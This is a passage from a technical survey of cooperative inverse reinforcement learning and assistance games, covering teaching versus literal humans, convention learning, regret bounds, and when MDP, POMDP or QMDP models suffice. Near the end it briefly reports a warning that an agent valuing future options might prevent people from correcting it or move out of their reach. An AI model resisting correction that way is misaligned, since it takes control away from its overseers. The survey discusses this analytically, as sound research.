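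An assistant that doesn't expect to be taught could still understand the teaching human's signal for soup, since only soup contains tomatoes. But she signals a sandwich by waiting, which only an assistant that expects to be taught would understand.

Malik and colleagues then deliberately mismatched the players in a version with three ingredients and four recipes. They varied whether the simulated human taught or acted literally and whether she made Boltzmann-rational mistakes, and they trained assistants to expect each of the four kinds of human. These are the shares of games in which the pair made the right recipe:

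| Simulated human | Assistant expects teaching, no mistakes | Expects teaching, mistakes | Expects literal, no mistakes | Expects literal, mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaching, mistakes | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, no mistakes | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, mistakes | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Averaged over the assistants, the pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human taught, whether or not she made mistakes. When she was literal, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she made no mistakes and about 40% if she did. The pattern was the same in a larger test that added humans who sometimes acted at random and humans who favored waiting.

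What the assistant expected made much less difference. With an error-free teacher, the assistant that expected an error-free literal human did as well as the one that expected teaching. With an error-free literal human, the assistant that expected teaching did slightly better (74% against 70%), but that difference is probably chance, since no assistant can beat a true best response to her. The simulation therefore supports teaching by the human more than it supports pragmatic reading by the assistant. A mismatch does more harm in the tea-and-coffee table, where the literal assistant brews tea whatever the human does, so teaching it achieves nothing.

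None of this shows whether real people teach. In a pilot study, 12 people prepared recipes on a screen with two virtual robots, one trained by solving the CIRL game and the other by IRL. Each game had two to five possible recipes and lasted two steps, with the robot moving first. Each participant played one game with each robot at each number of recipes.

Overall, the CIRL robot's advantage was marginally significant (p = 0.08). The two robots did about equally well with two, three or four recipes. The CIRL robot did significantly better with five, though that comparison is based on 12 games per robot. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the CIRL robot, and nine found it easier to work with.

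However, the experimenters had told the participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer" that didn't. The study therefore tested how well people do once they know what the assistant expects, not whether they would find out. Ten of the 12 participants also had a technical background. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots, which may be the most suggestive result. One said she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible, whichever robot she was working with. If most people do this without being told to, a designer can count on some teaching from the start.

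### Which wrong assumption costs more

A designer who doesn't know whether people will teach has to choose an assumption anyway. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argued that the literal one is safer. Let $V(H,A)$ be the value of a pair, with $H_L$ and $H_T$ for the literal and teaching human and $A_L$ and $A_P$ for the literal and pragmatic assistant. They prove that

$$V(H_T,A_P) \ge V(H_T,A_L) \ge V(H_L,A_L) \ge V(H_L,A_P).$$

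The left inequality holds because the pragmatic assistant is a best response to the teaching human, and the right one holds because the literal assistant is a best response to the literal human. The middle one is an assumption about people, that a teaching human does at least as well with a literal assistant as a literal human would, even if her teaching isn't perfect. It follows that mistaking a teaching human for a literal one never gives a lower value than mistaking a literal human for a teaching one.

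The tea-and-coffee game violates the middle assumption. Its four values, in the order of the ranking, are 5.4, 3.8, 4.4 and 3.6, so the second is lower than the third. The conclusion still holds here, because the teaching human and the literal assistant earn 3.8, while the literal human and the pragmatic assistant earn 3.6. But a small change to the prior reverses it. If tea has probability 0.55 instead of 0.6, the two pairs earn 3.65 and 3.8 respectively. So the theorem covers people who teach in a way that suits a literal learner, but not people who follow a convention that the learner doesn't know.

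The ranking compares one human and assistant with a different human and a different assistant, but a designer chooses only the assistant. With a teaching human, choosing the wrong assistant lowers the value from 5.4 to 3.8, a loss of 1.6. With a literal human, the wrong choice lowers it from 4.4 to 3.6, a loss of 0.8. Wrongly assuming that the human is literal therefore loses more than wrongly assuming that the human teaches. Where its assumption holds, the ranking does show that the literal assistant has the better worst case. That matters to a cautious designer, but it isn't a reason to prefer the literal assistant when most people teach.

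The evidence from real teachers is harder to dismiss. Milli and Dragan reused demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Each person moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or dangerous (−2 points a step), so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. The others learned that another person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn money for that person's points. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles, which they didn't need to do to reach the goal.

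Milli and Dragan gave the demonstrations to two simulated robots and measured how often each guessed the right reward function. The pragmatic robot used a leading cognitive model of teaching, with settings fitted to the human data. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were being literal than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one when people were teaching, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot was more accurate when simulated teachers followed the cognitive model exactly, so it lost its advantage with real teachers because they don't match the model.

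Part of the gap arises because people differ. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who had no reason to teach, but the teaching model better described only 70.0% of those who had one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so mixed behaviour can't explain the whole gap, and the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

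Giving the pragmatic robot a better model of teachers didn't help either. A mixture of literal and teaching behaviour predicted people's moves far better than either alone, but a robot using the mixture guessed the reward no more accurately. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting actions from goals and still be worse at inferring goals from actions. They prove this with a small example, though the worse predictor infers the goal better there only because its error offsets an error in the prior. With the correct prior, the better predictor also infers the goal better. The warning still applies when every available model is wrong in some way, as models of people usually are.

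The demonstrators in this experiment were teaching a person, and none of them saw a robot respond, so they could not notice a misunderstanding and change how they taught. The results are therefore good evidence about the first demonstration someone gives, but provide little evidence about later ones, when the person has seen how the robot responds.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* counters that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does and so leaves her more control over the outcome, even if its model of her is inaccurate. In the tea-and-coffee game, for example, a coffee drinker can't get coffee from the literal assistant whatever she fetches, but either kind of drinker can get the right drink from the pragmatic assistant once she has worked out how it responds. The 2026 paper supports its argument with proofs and a worked example rather than tests with people, and the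 extra control only helps a user who works out how the assistant responds.

### Conventions people already share

People don't have to invent every signal, since they already share a language and have plenty of practice reading one another's intentions. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying et al., 2024) describes an assistant that uses this shared background. It considers plans the person might have and uses a language model to estimate how likely she would be to give her instruction under each one. It combines these estimates with what she has done so far, then acts to keep the expected cost of reaching her goal low. An instruction that is ambiguous on its own may have only one sensible meaning given what she is doing.

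In a puzzle game and a simulated household, this assistant was more accurate and more helpful than one that followed instructions literally, and its inferences closely matched those of human raters. This is evidence that a pragmatic assistant can read ordinary instructions roughly as people would. The results do not show that users change how they give instructions once they have such an assistant. The 2025 study of AssistanceZero has a similar limit, because each of its 16 participants built only one house with it.

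Teaching also requires some idea of what the learner already believes. In the solution to a CIRL game, the human can calculate the assistant's belief exactly. Li, Shi and colleagues consider this unrealistic in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026). Their simulated human keeps several guesses about the robot's belief. After each of the robot's actions, she gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely, and she teaches according to the updated estimate.

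This removes one strong assumption, but the human must still know the robot's policy to judge which beliefs make an action likely, so the two must already share a convention. The robot's half of the method also uses the robot's actual belief in place of the human's estimate of it, on the grounds that the estimate will eventually match the belief. The method can track a partner whose policy is known, but it doesn't explain how either side learns the other's policy.

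### Learning a convention through repeated play

If people and assistants don't start with the same convention, they may be able to learn one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure how well a pair does this over $T$ rounds by its assistance regret, which compares what the pair earned with what the best fixed policy pair would have earned on the same sequence of preferences:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{t},\pi_A^{t};\theta_t).$$

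Here $\theta_t$ is her preference in round $t$, $\pi_H^t$ and $\pi_A^t$ are the policies the two use in that round, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The target is α times the total reward of the best policy pair, so the two must match that total when α = 1 and reach about 63% of it when α = 1 − 1/e. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round goes to zero over time.

In this method, the assistant runs a separate learning program for each action the human can take. In the tea-and-coffee game, one program learns what to brew after a cup and the other after a strainer, and each updates only when its object appears.

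Suppose the assistant always brews tea at first, and the human begins to fetch the strainer for tea and the cup for coffee. The average initially falls from 4.4 to 3.8, because the assistant earns only 2 points whenever it sees a cup, since she always wants coffee when she fetches one. If she were literal, three such failures in a row would have probability 0.4³, or about 6%. Once the assistant tries coffee and earns 6, it has reason to keep brewing coffee when it sees a cup, and the average rises to 5.4. If the assistant takes $n$ rounds to switch, the pair has lost 0.6$n$ points compared with keeping the original behavior. It then gains one point a round over the original average and breaks even after another 0.6$n$ rounds.

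She has to keep signalling while the score is down, which the alternating search for best responses would not do. The assistant also has to see the score. If tea and coffee were equally likely and it never found out whether it had brewed the right drink, it couldn't work out from her actions alone which object stood for which drink. A real assistant would need some substitute for the score, such as a rating or a correction.

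In general, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that regret against the 63% target grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The exponent comes from how often the human changes her policy, which her algorithm does at most about $\sqrt{T}$ times. An assistant that has to keep up with $p$ changes has a total regret of about $\sqrt{Tp}$, which is $T^{3/4}$ when $p = \sqrt{T}$. The average regret per round therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many.

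A second pair of algorithms reduces the total to about $T^{1/2}$, so halving the average shortfall takes only four times as many rounds. Before the game, the players agree on a code in which sequences of human actions stand for assistant policies. When the human changes her policy, she uses the code to tell the assistant its new policy, and the assistant adopts it without further experiments. In the tea-and-coffee game the assistant has four policies, so two rounds of choosing cups or strainers are enough to name any of them. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $T$.

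The map gives a faster rate, but it is also a convention that somebody has to establish first. This requirement is reasonable if the assistant comes with instructions that people read, or if both sides can use ordinary language as the code. Whether players can reach the faster rate without such an agreement is an open problem.

The guarantees also require the sequence of preferences to be fixed before play starts, even though the players don't know it. If preferences can depend on what has happened so far, an adversary can choose them to defeat any learner. For example, suppose there are three possible preferences and two signals, and the only reward is for guessing the preference. Some fixed policy pair, chosen in hindsight, always guesses correctly in at least two thirds of the rounds, but the adversary can keep the learners to at most half on average. The theorems also don't cover cases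 without an adversary, such as when real users give an assistant harder jobs after it has done well at easy ones.

### Why efficient algorithms stop at 63%

The 63% reflects the difficulty of the problem, not a weakness of these particular algorithms. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show this by turning a known hard problem, maximum coverage, into an assistance game. The maximum coverage problem is to choose $k$ sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. In the corresponding game, each element is a possible preference, and each set is an action that satisfies the preferences it contains. The human has $k$ signals, which have no effect on the reward.

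If a person has $k$ signals, a deterministic assistant can respond with at most $k$ different actions, and she can get what she wants exactly when one of them satisfies her preference. The best policy pair therefore uses the $k$ actions most likely to include one that satisfies her. Suppose a cook knows three dishes and a guest has six possible moods. One dish suits moods 1 to 4, another suits 1, 2 and 5, and the last suits 3, 4 and 6. If the guest has two signals, a cook who starts with the dish that suits the most moods can satisfy only five moods, but the other two dishes together satisfy all six.

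Picking the most useful addition at each step always covers at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible total. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard. The human's algorithm reaches the same share but is more complicated, because it also has to avoid changing its policy too often. Like the modified Bellman update, it searches only over the assistant's policies and lets the human respond to each as well as she can.

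The proof for repeated play uses a learner to solve the coverage problem. Feige showed that it is hard to distinguish between collections in which some $k$ sets cover everything and collections in which no $k$ sets cover much more than 63%. Suppose an efficient learner could guarantee a larger share, with regret that grows more slowly than $T$ and only polynomially with the size of the game. After enough rounds, its average reward could be used to tell which kind of collection it had been given. This would be a fast randomised test that sometimes misses a full cover but never reports one that isn't there. Problems with such tests make up the class RP, so the learner can exist only if RP = NP, which most theorists doubt.

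This limit applies to algorithms that must handle every game, and it matters only when there are many preferences and actions. Two people can easily find the best convention for tea and coffee. In a large game, though, a person and an assistant could settle on a shared convention that is far from the best one.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The evidence so far comes from simulated partners, from people who were told what the robot expected, and from teachers who never saw their pupil respond. The missing experiment would have people play many rounds of a game like tea-and-coffee with the same assistant, for money, without being told how it interprets their actions. The experimenters would randomly assign each person a literal assistant, a pragmatic assistant or one that learns from the score. They would record the points and what each person does for each preference over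 time.

The main question is whether people given the pragmatic assistant begin to teach. If they all start out literal, they at first earn 3.6 points a round, compared with 4.4 for those with the literal assistant. But a tea drinker who keeps getting coffee has a good reason to try the strainer, and if she catches on, the pair earns 5.4 a round. If that takes her ten rounds, the pair is eight points behind by then and makes up the difference over the next eight rounds. The literal assistant would be the better choice if people never caught on, or if catching on took longer than they normally use such a product.

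Two additions to the experiment would distinguish learning a convention from merely being informative. In one version of the game, two opposite signals would be equally good, and half of the pragmatic assistants would use each. If people adapt to whichever signal they are given, they are learning a convention, but if they do well with only one, they are relying on a habit they already had, which a designer could identify and build into the assistant. In the other version, the experimenters would replace the assistant halfway through, without telling people, with one that uses the opposite signal, and count how many rounds the score takes to recover. An assistant that learns from the score should speed up this recovery, unless it and the person keep changing their signals at the same time.

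## When a simpler model gives the same answer

Nobody has run that experiment, so a designer must choose a model without knowing whether people will learn an assistant's convention. In some tasks the choice doesn't matter, because the best policy in a simpler model is also best in the richer one. Several conditions guarantee this, and a designer can learn to recognise the ways each can fail.

### The assistant knows what she wants, or she can say it

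If the assistant knows θ and both players see the world state, they always have the same information. One planner can choose both players' actions, so an MDP is enough. In the tea-and-coffee game, the MDP gives the value of 6.

For the game to be an MDP, both players must see the world state, even if the assistant already knows what the person wants. In the CUDA game of Emmons and colleagues, the assistant knows exactly what the person wants, but the game isn't an MDP because only the assistant sees which versions are compatible. An MDP can also have several best solutions, in which case the players still need a way to choose the same one.

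The most common failure is probably that the designer wrote down the wrong reward. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the example of a robot that is supposed to cross a room and breaks the furniture to get there faster.

When the assistant doesn't know θ, the quickest way to reduce the problem to an MDP is for the person to say what she wants. In a CIRL game, θ is the only thing the assistant can't see and it never changes, so one complete and truthful message at the start is enough. She has no reason to lie, because they share the reward. The message can also be short. A house in the Minecraft game is a choice among ten contents for each of 1,100 locations, which fits in a file of under 500 bytes. If players could send the assistant that file, it could build the house from it. But describing the same house aloud, block by block,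 could easily take more effort than the help would save.

When both sides have private information, one message isn't enough, because new observations keep arriving. If messages are free and arrive instantly, the players do best by sharing every observation. Pynadath and Tambe (2011) proved this in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* for teams whose members can describe everything they have just observed. The members of a team that shares everything can work out what each member of a team that shares less would have said and done, and do the same, so they score at least as high.

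Once the members share everything, they act like one decision-maker who receives all the observations, so the Dec-POMDP becomes a POMDP. The two listeners in the tiger problem, for example, could act on their pooled belief, which neither can compute alone. If the observations together determine the state, an MDP is enough. The table gives the complexity of finding the best policies in each case, according to Pynadath and Tambe:

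| | Each player sees the state | The observations together determine the state | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Messages with a price | P | NEXP | NEXP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE |

CIRL games belong in the middle column, because the human's observations determine the state and θ by themselves. (The NEXP entries describe the hardest games in that column, and CIRL games are easier.)

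Goldman and Zilberstein point out that if each message reduces the players' reward, planning when to communicate is as hard in the worst case as the problem without communication. This holds even if each exchange reveals everything to the players, because the penalty may be so large that they never send a message.

Suppose the person in the tea-and-coffee game can say which drink she wants, but loses $c$ points if she does. If she always speaks, the value is 6 − $c$. If she speaks only when she wants coffee, the assistant can take silence to mean tea, and the value rises to 6 − 0.4$c$. This is better than signalling with the strainer, which is worth 5.4, as long as $c$ is below 1.5. Finding this solution is a two-player problem again, because the planner has to decide both what she says for each drink and what the assistant infers from silence.

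A simple rule is to speak when the chance of a misunderstanding multiplied by the loss it would cause is greater than the penalty for sending a message. STEAM, an earlier program for coordinating teams of agents, used a rule of this kind. With a literal human in the tea-and-coffee game, the chance of the wrong drink is 0.4 and the loss is 4, so the product is 1.6, the same limit found earlier for the assistant's question. However, Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM communicated too much in a significant range of settings.

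People may also be unable to say what they want, even when saying it would take no effort. For example, someone who is still finding out which drink she likes has no θ to report.

### The assistant can't affect what it learns

A POMDP is hard to solve partly because the assistant has to consider how each action will change its beliefs. If its actions don't affect what it learns about θ, a simpler model is often enough.

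One extreme is an assistant that will learn nothing more. Its belief $b$ stays the same, so it can average the rewards once,

$$\bar R(s,a) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, R(s,a;\theta),$$

and solve an ordinary MDP with the result. This is why the paperclip robot could act on the mean of θ once the human had stopped demonstrating.

The method fails if evidence is still coming in. Suppose the assistant brews one drink a day for two days, and can see on the first day whether the person likes it. An assistant that maximizes the average reward brews tea on both days, for an expected 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. An assistant that uses her reaction brews tea on the first day and the right drink on the second, for an expected 2.4 + 4 = 6.4. A designer can fix this case by having the assistant update its belief and solve the MDP again each day, but such an assistant still assigns no value to an action whose only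 benefit is learning what she likes.

At the other extreme, the assistant will know θ at the next step whatever it does now. The designer can then solve one MDP for each value of θ, which gives the value $Q^*(s,a;\theta)$ of taking action $a$ and acting perfectly afterwards. The best action is the one with the highest

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q^*(s,a;\theta).$$

This is the QMDP rule. It is exact when the uncertainty is about to be resolved, for instance when a customer is walking up to the counter to order. For other POMDPs it is an optimistic approximation, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes it as rarely tight.

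QMDP can fail when the assistant is able to ask the literal human which drink she wants while she is fetching the cup. Suppose asking deducts $c$ points. QMDP scores each action as if the assistant will know the answer by the time it brews, whether or not it asks. Asking therefore scores 6 − $c$ and staying silent scores 6, so the assistant stays silent for any $c$ above zero. It then has to brew without knowing, chooses tea, and gets 4.4. The POMDP solution is to ask whenever $c$ is below 1.6. If $c$ is 0.5, asking is worth 5.5, so using QMDP loses 1.1 points.

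QMDP may still select a question when asking is the only way to postpone the decision. After she has fetched the cup, it would assign a value of 4 − $c$ to asking and 2.4 to brewing tea. But it would assign the same value to any other delay that reduced the reward by $c$, because it assigns no value to the information in the answer.

Turner and colleagues study what lies between these extremes in their delayed-specification games, where the assistant learns θ only after a delay, like the robot that made dough before it could ask about the filling. The length of the delay is random, and the assistant can't change it. Suppose that the reward depends only on the state, and that she reveals θ with the same probability $p$ at each step. The value of being in state $s$ before she has spoken is then

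$$U(s) = p\, E\left[V^*_\theta(s)\right] + (1-p)\left[\bar R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, U(s')\right],$$

where $V^*_\theta(s)$ is the most the assistant can earn from $s$ once it knows θ. With probability $p$ it learns θ now and earns that amount, averaged over what θ might be. Otherwise it collects the average reward for one step and moves on. This is the equation of an MDP, so the designer doesn't have to solve a POMDP. When $p$ is close to 0, it gives nearly the same advice as the MDP with average rewards, and when $p$ is close to 1, nearly the same advice as QMDP.

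In one example, a driver is waiting for a passenger whose route is still unknown. The driver can wait at the edge of town, earning 1 point a minute by delivering parcels, or wait in the centre and earn nothing. The next passenger will be worth 2 points on average to a driver at the edge and 4 to a driver in the centre. If a passenger appears each minute with probability $p$, the driver waits $(1-p)/p$ minutes on average, so waiting at the edge is worth $2 + (1-p)/p$ and waiting in the centre is worth 4. The edge is better when $p$ is below one third. The average-reward MDP's policy is always to wait at the edge and QMDP's is always to wait in the centre, so each is right for only some values of $p$.

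If the chance of a revelation changes over time, the best policy may depend on the time as well as the state. The model fails more seriously if the assistant can affect when the human corrects it. Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent that values being able to pursue many future goals might prevent people from correcting it in order to keep its current goal, or wander so far off that they can't easily reach it. The model can't represent an assistant preventing correction, because nothing the assistant does in the model changes when the revelation comes.

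### The human's habits don't depend on the assistant

An assistance POMDP gives the right answer when the person will follow the same policy whichever assistant she gets. This is a reasonable assumption for an assistant people use only once, such as a help window on a website, because they have no time to learn how it responds.

The human doesn't have to be literal. If she already has the habit of fetching the strainer when she wants tea and the cup when she wants coffee, an assistant that solves the POMDP learns to infer the drink from the item, and they earn 5.4. A designer who knew the human's policy in the optimal pair could always find the assistant's policy by solving the POMDP, so the hard part of a CIRL game is finding the human's policy.

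The simpler model typically fails when a regular user adapts to the assistant. A designer can check for this by working out the human's best response to the finished assistant, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did in the paperclip game. However, a pair can pass this check without being optimal, as the literal pair in the tea-and-coffee game does with a value of only 4.4.

### Teaching is free

A CIRL game can be easy to solve even when the human does adapt. This is true of the games mentioned earlier that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls "action-separable", in which every goal has its own signal and using that signal loses no reward. The human moves first in these games, and the robot sees her action before it responds.

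The paper begins with how much a robot can infer from a literal human. Suppose she always picks one of the best actions for her goal, and chooses at random if several are equally good. Let $k_\theta$ be the number of best actions for goal θ. If the robot sees an action $a$ that is among the best for θ, its belief in θ becomes

$$b'(\theta \mid a) = \frac{b(\theta)/k_\theta}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')/k_{\theta'}},$$

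where the sum covers every goal for which $a$ is among the best actions. This is less than 1 whenever $a$ is also a best action for some other goal that the robot considers possible. The paper calls it an inference ceiling, because the robot can't get past it by assuming that she is more rational.

In the block-building example, call the shape that needs both remaining blocks at the side "wide", and the one that needs one at the side and one on top "tall". Each correct block is worth +1 and each incorrect one −1, which gives these totals:

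| Human's block, robot's block | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| side, side | 2 | 0 |
| side, top | 0 | 2 |
| top, side | 0 | 2 |
| top, top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 in "wide". That is below the limit of one third found earlier, so the robot builds the tall shape whatever she does.

The paper's method works out how a human would teach this robot, and then how a second robot should interpret the teaching. Someone who wants the wide shape scores 0 with the first robot whichever signal she gives, so she has no reason to prefer one. The method breaks this tie by having her plan for a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. At the noise level in the paper's plots, the robot answers a side block with another side block about 34% of the time. Someone who wants the wide shape then averages 0.68 by starting at the side and −0.24 by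 starting on top. Someone who wants the tall shape averages 1.32 by starting at the side and 1.76 by starting on top. Their best first moves now differ, so the second robot can treat a side block as proof that the person wants the wide shape. The noise is needed only to break the tie, so the final policies don't include any, and they score 2 for either shape.

A game is action-separable at a given state and belief if two conditions hold. First, no action is among the teaching human's best for more than one goal. Second, after any of these best actions, the players can still earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The theorem follows because the robot learns the goal from the first action, the players then earn the known-reward value for every goal, and no policy pair can earn more.

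A program can check both requirements and compute the policies in time proportional to $|\Theta| \cdot |A^H| \cdot |A^R|$, once it has the values of the MDPs in which the goal is known. With ten goals and ten actions for each player, the program goes through 1,000 combinations, while a one-round game of that size has $10^{20}$ deterministic policy pairs.

The tea-and-coffee game isn't action-separable. Fetching the strainer signals that a person wants tea, but it loses her a point, so she can then get at most 5 instead of 6. If the strainer were worth 2 to her, the same as the cup, a literal person who wants tea would fetch either object at random. Seeing the cup would raise the assistant's belief in coffee only from 0.4 to 0.57, so it would brew coffee, and half of the people who want tea would get the wrong drink. That pair would earn 4.8. If everyone who wants tea fetched the strainer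 instead, they would lose nothing, the assistant would always know which drink to brew, and the value would be 6.

The theorem also fails if there are more goals than human actions, because some goals must then share a signal. The paper leaves those games to future work. The result also depends on real people using the right signals. The paper suggests that the literal human could serve as a common starting point, much as strangers who have to meet but haven't agreed on a time might both choose noon. It doesn't test this with people.

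### Only the human has private information

If the assistant has seen nothing that the human hasn't, an imaginary coordinator can plan for both players, and a POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states is enough. In Emmons and colleagues' exact test, this condition holds if and only if some function computes the assistant's observations from the human's.

If a person never opens the log of everything a coding agent reads, the agent still has private information. The test depends on what she observes, so keeping a log isn't enough to satisfy it.

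Even when both players have private information, a simpler model is enough if their jobs are separate enough. Goldman and Zilberstein describe the simplest case, in which each agent's actions and observations concern only its own part of the world, the agents' combined observations determine the state, and the shared reward is the sum of a reward for each part. The Dec-POMDP is then equivalent to several independent MDPs. For example, a person packing her books doesn't need to know how many dishes the assistant has packed in the next room. The equivalence no longer holds once the reward depends on both jobs together. In one of Goldman and Zilberstein's examples, two rovers on Mars waste time if they both run the same experiment, so each rover's best plan depends on the other's.

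### Two easier problems that bound the answer

Many real tasks don't meet any of these conditions exactly. A designer can still find out how much a richer model might add by solving two easier problems. One fixes the human's policy and finds the assistant's best response, and the other assumes that the assistant knows the reward. Their values satisfy

$$V_{\text{fixed human}} \;\le\; V_{\text{optimal pair}} \;\le\; V_{\text{known reward}}.$$

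The fixed human and her assistant are one of the available policy pairs, so the best pair can't do worse than they do. Knowing the reward can't make the players worse off, so the best they could do if both knew it is an upper bound. If both players have private information about the world, the upper bound also has to assume that they both see the state.

In the tea-and-coffee game the bounds are 4.4 and 6, so solving the full game can add at most 1.6, and it adds 1. In the paperclip game the bounds are 69.0 and about 69.28, so even perfect teaching could improve the result by only 0.4%, and a designer who cares about the average doesn't need to solve the full game.

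The bounds sometimes meet even in a game that seems to need a Dec-POMDP. In the CUDA game, a human who installs any version in the list succeeds every time when paired with the assistant that works best with her. No other pair of strategies can do better, so there is no need to solve the two-player problem.

A wide gap between the bounds is less informative, because the upper bound may not be achievable. If the kitchen had no strainer, the bounds would still be 4.4 and 6, but the human would have no way to signal, so the best pair would earn 4.4.

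When every goal can have its own action as a signal, a quick way to improve the lower bound is to subtract the average reward lost by signalling from the known-reward value. In the tea-and-coffee game, signalling with the strainer loses 1 point for the 60% of people who want tea, so the optimal pair must earn at least 6 − 0.6 = 5.4. The upper bound is 6, so the optimal pair can earn at most 0.6 more than that.

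The lower bound doesn't need an exact solution either. Any assistant policy gives a valid lower bound if the designer can compute its average reward with the fixed human, or estimate it from enough simulated games. The upper bound needs more care, because a poor solution to the known-reward problem gives a value that the optimal pair might exceed.

The test relies on a fixed model of the human. If real people behave differently, the assistant may earn less with them than the lower bound. In the bandit experiments, for example, a robot with the wrong model of a learner made her worse off. The upper bound doesn't depend on how the human chooses her actions, but both bounds depend on the designer's list of goals and their probabilities.

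Averages can also hide people whom the assistant fails completely. In the block-building game, suppose only 1% of people want the wide shape. The literal pair earns 1.98 on average and the known-reward value is 2, so the gap is 0.02. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still calls this robot incorrigible, because someone who wants the wide shape can't get it, whatever she does.

Two policy pairs can earn the same reward in ways that people would judge very differently. In the game with mislabelled machines, the dishonest display and the honest display with a signalling user both earn 10.5, so the bounds don't separate them. A designer who cares about honesty, or about whether the assistant asks before it acts, has to examine the policies themselves.

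| Condition | Sufficient model | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows the reward and both players see the state | MDP | The designer's reward leaves out something she cares about |
| She can state θ fully and truthfully for free | MDP after one message | She can't put it into words, or doing so takes effort |
| Both players can share every observation for free | POMDP, or MDP if the observations together determine the state | Messages have a price, so the players must plan when to talk |
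| The assistant will learn nothing more about θ | MDP with the average reward | It could still watch her reactions or ask |
| The assistant will know θ at the next step whatever it does | QMDP | It has to pay for the answer |
| She reveals θ with a fixed probability at each step, and the assistant learns nothing before then | MDP that weighs present reward against future options | The assistant can affect when she corrects it |
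| Her policy is the same whichever assistant she gets | Assistance POMDP | She adapts as she gets used to it |
| Every goal has its own signal, and sending it loses no reward | Known-reward MDPs and one round of best responses | Signals cost reward, or there are more goals than actions |
| Only the human has private information | Coordinator's POMDP | The assistant has read something that she hasn't |
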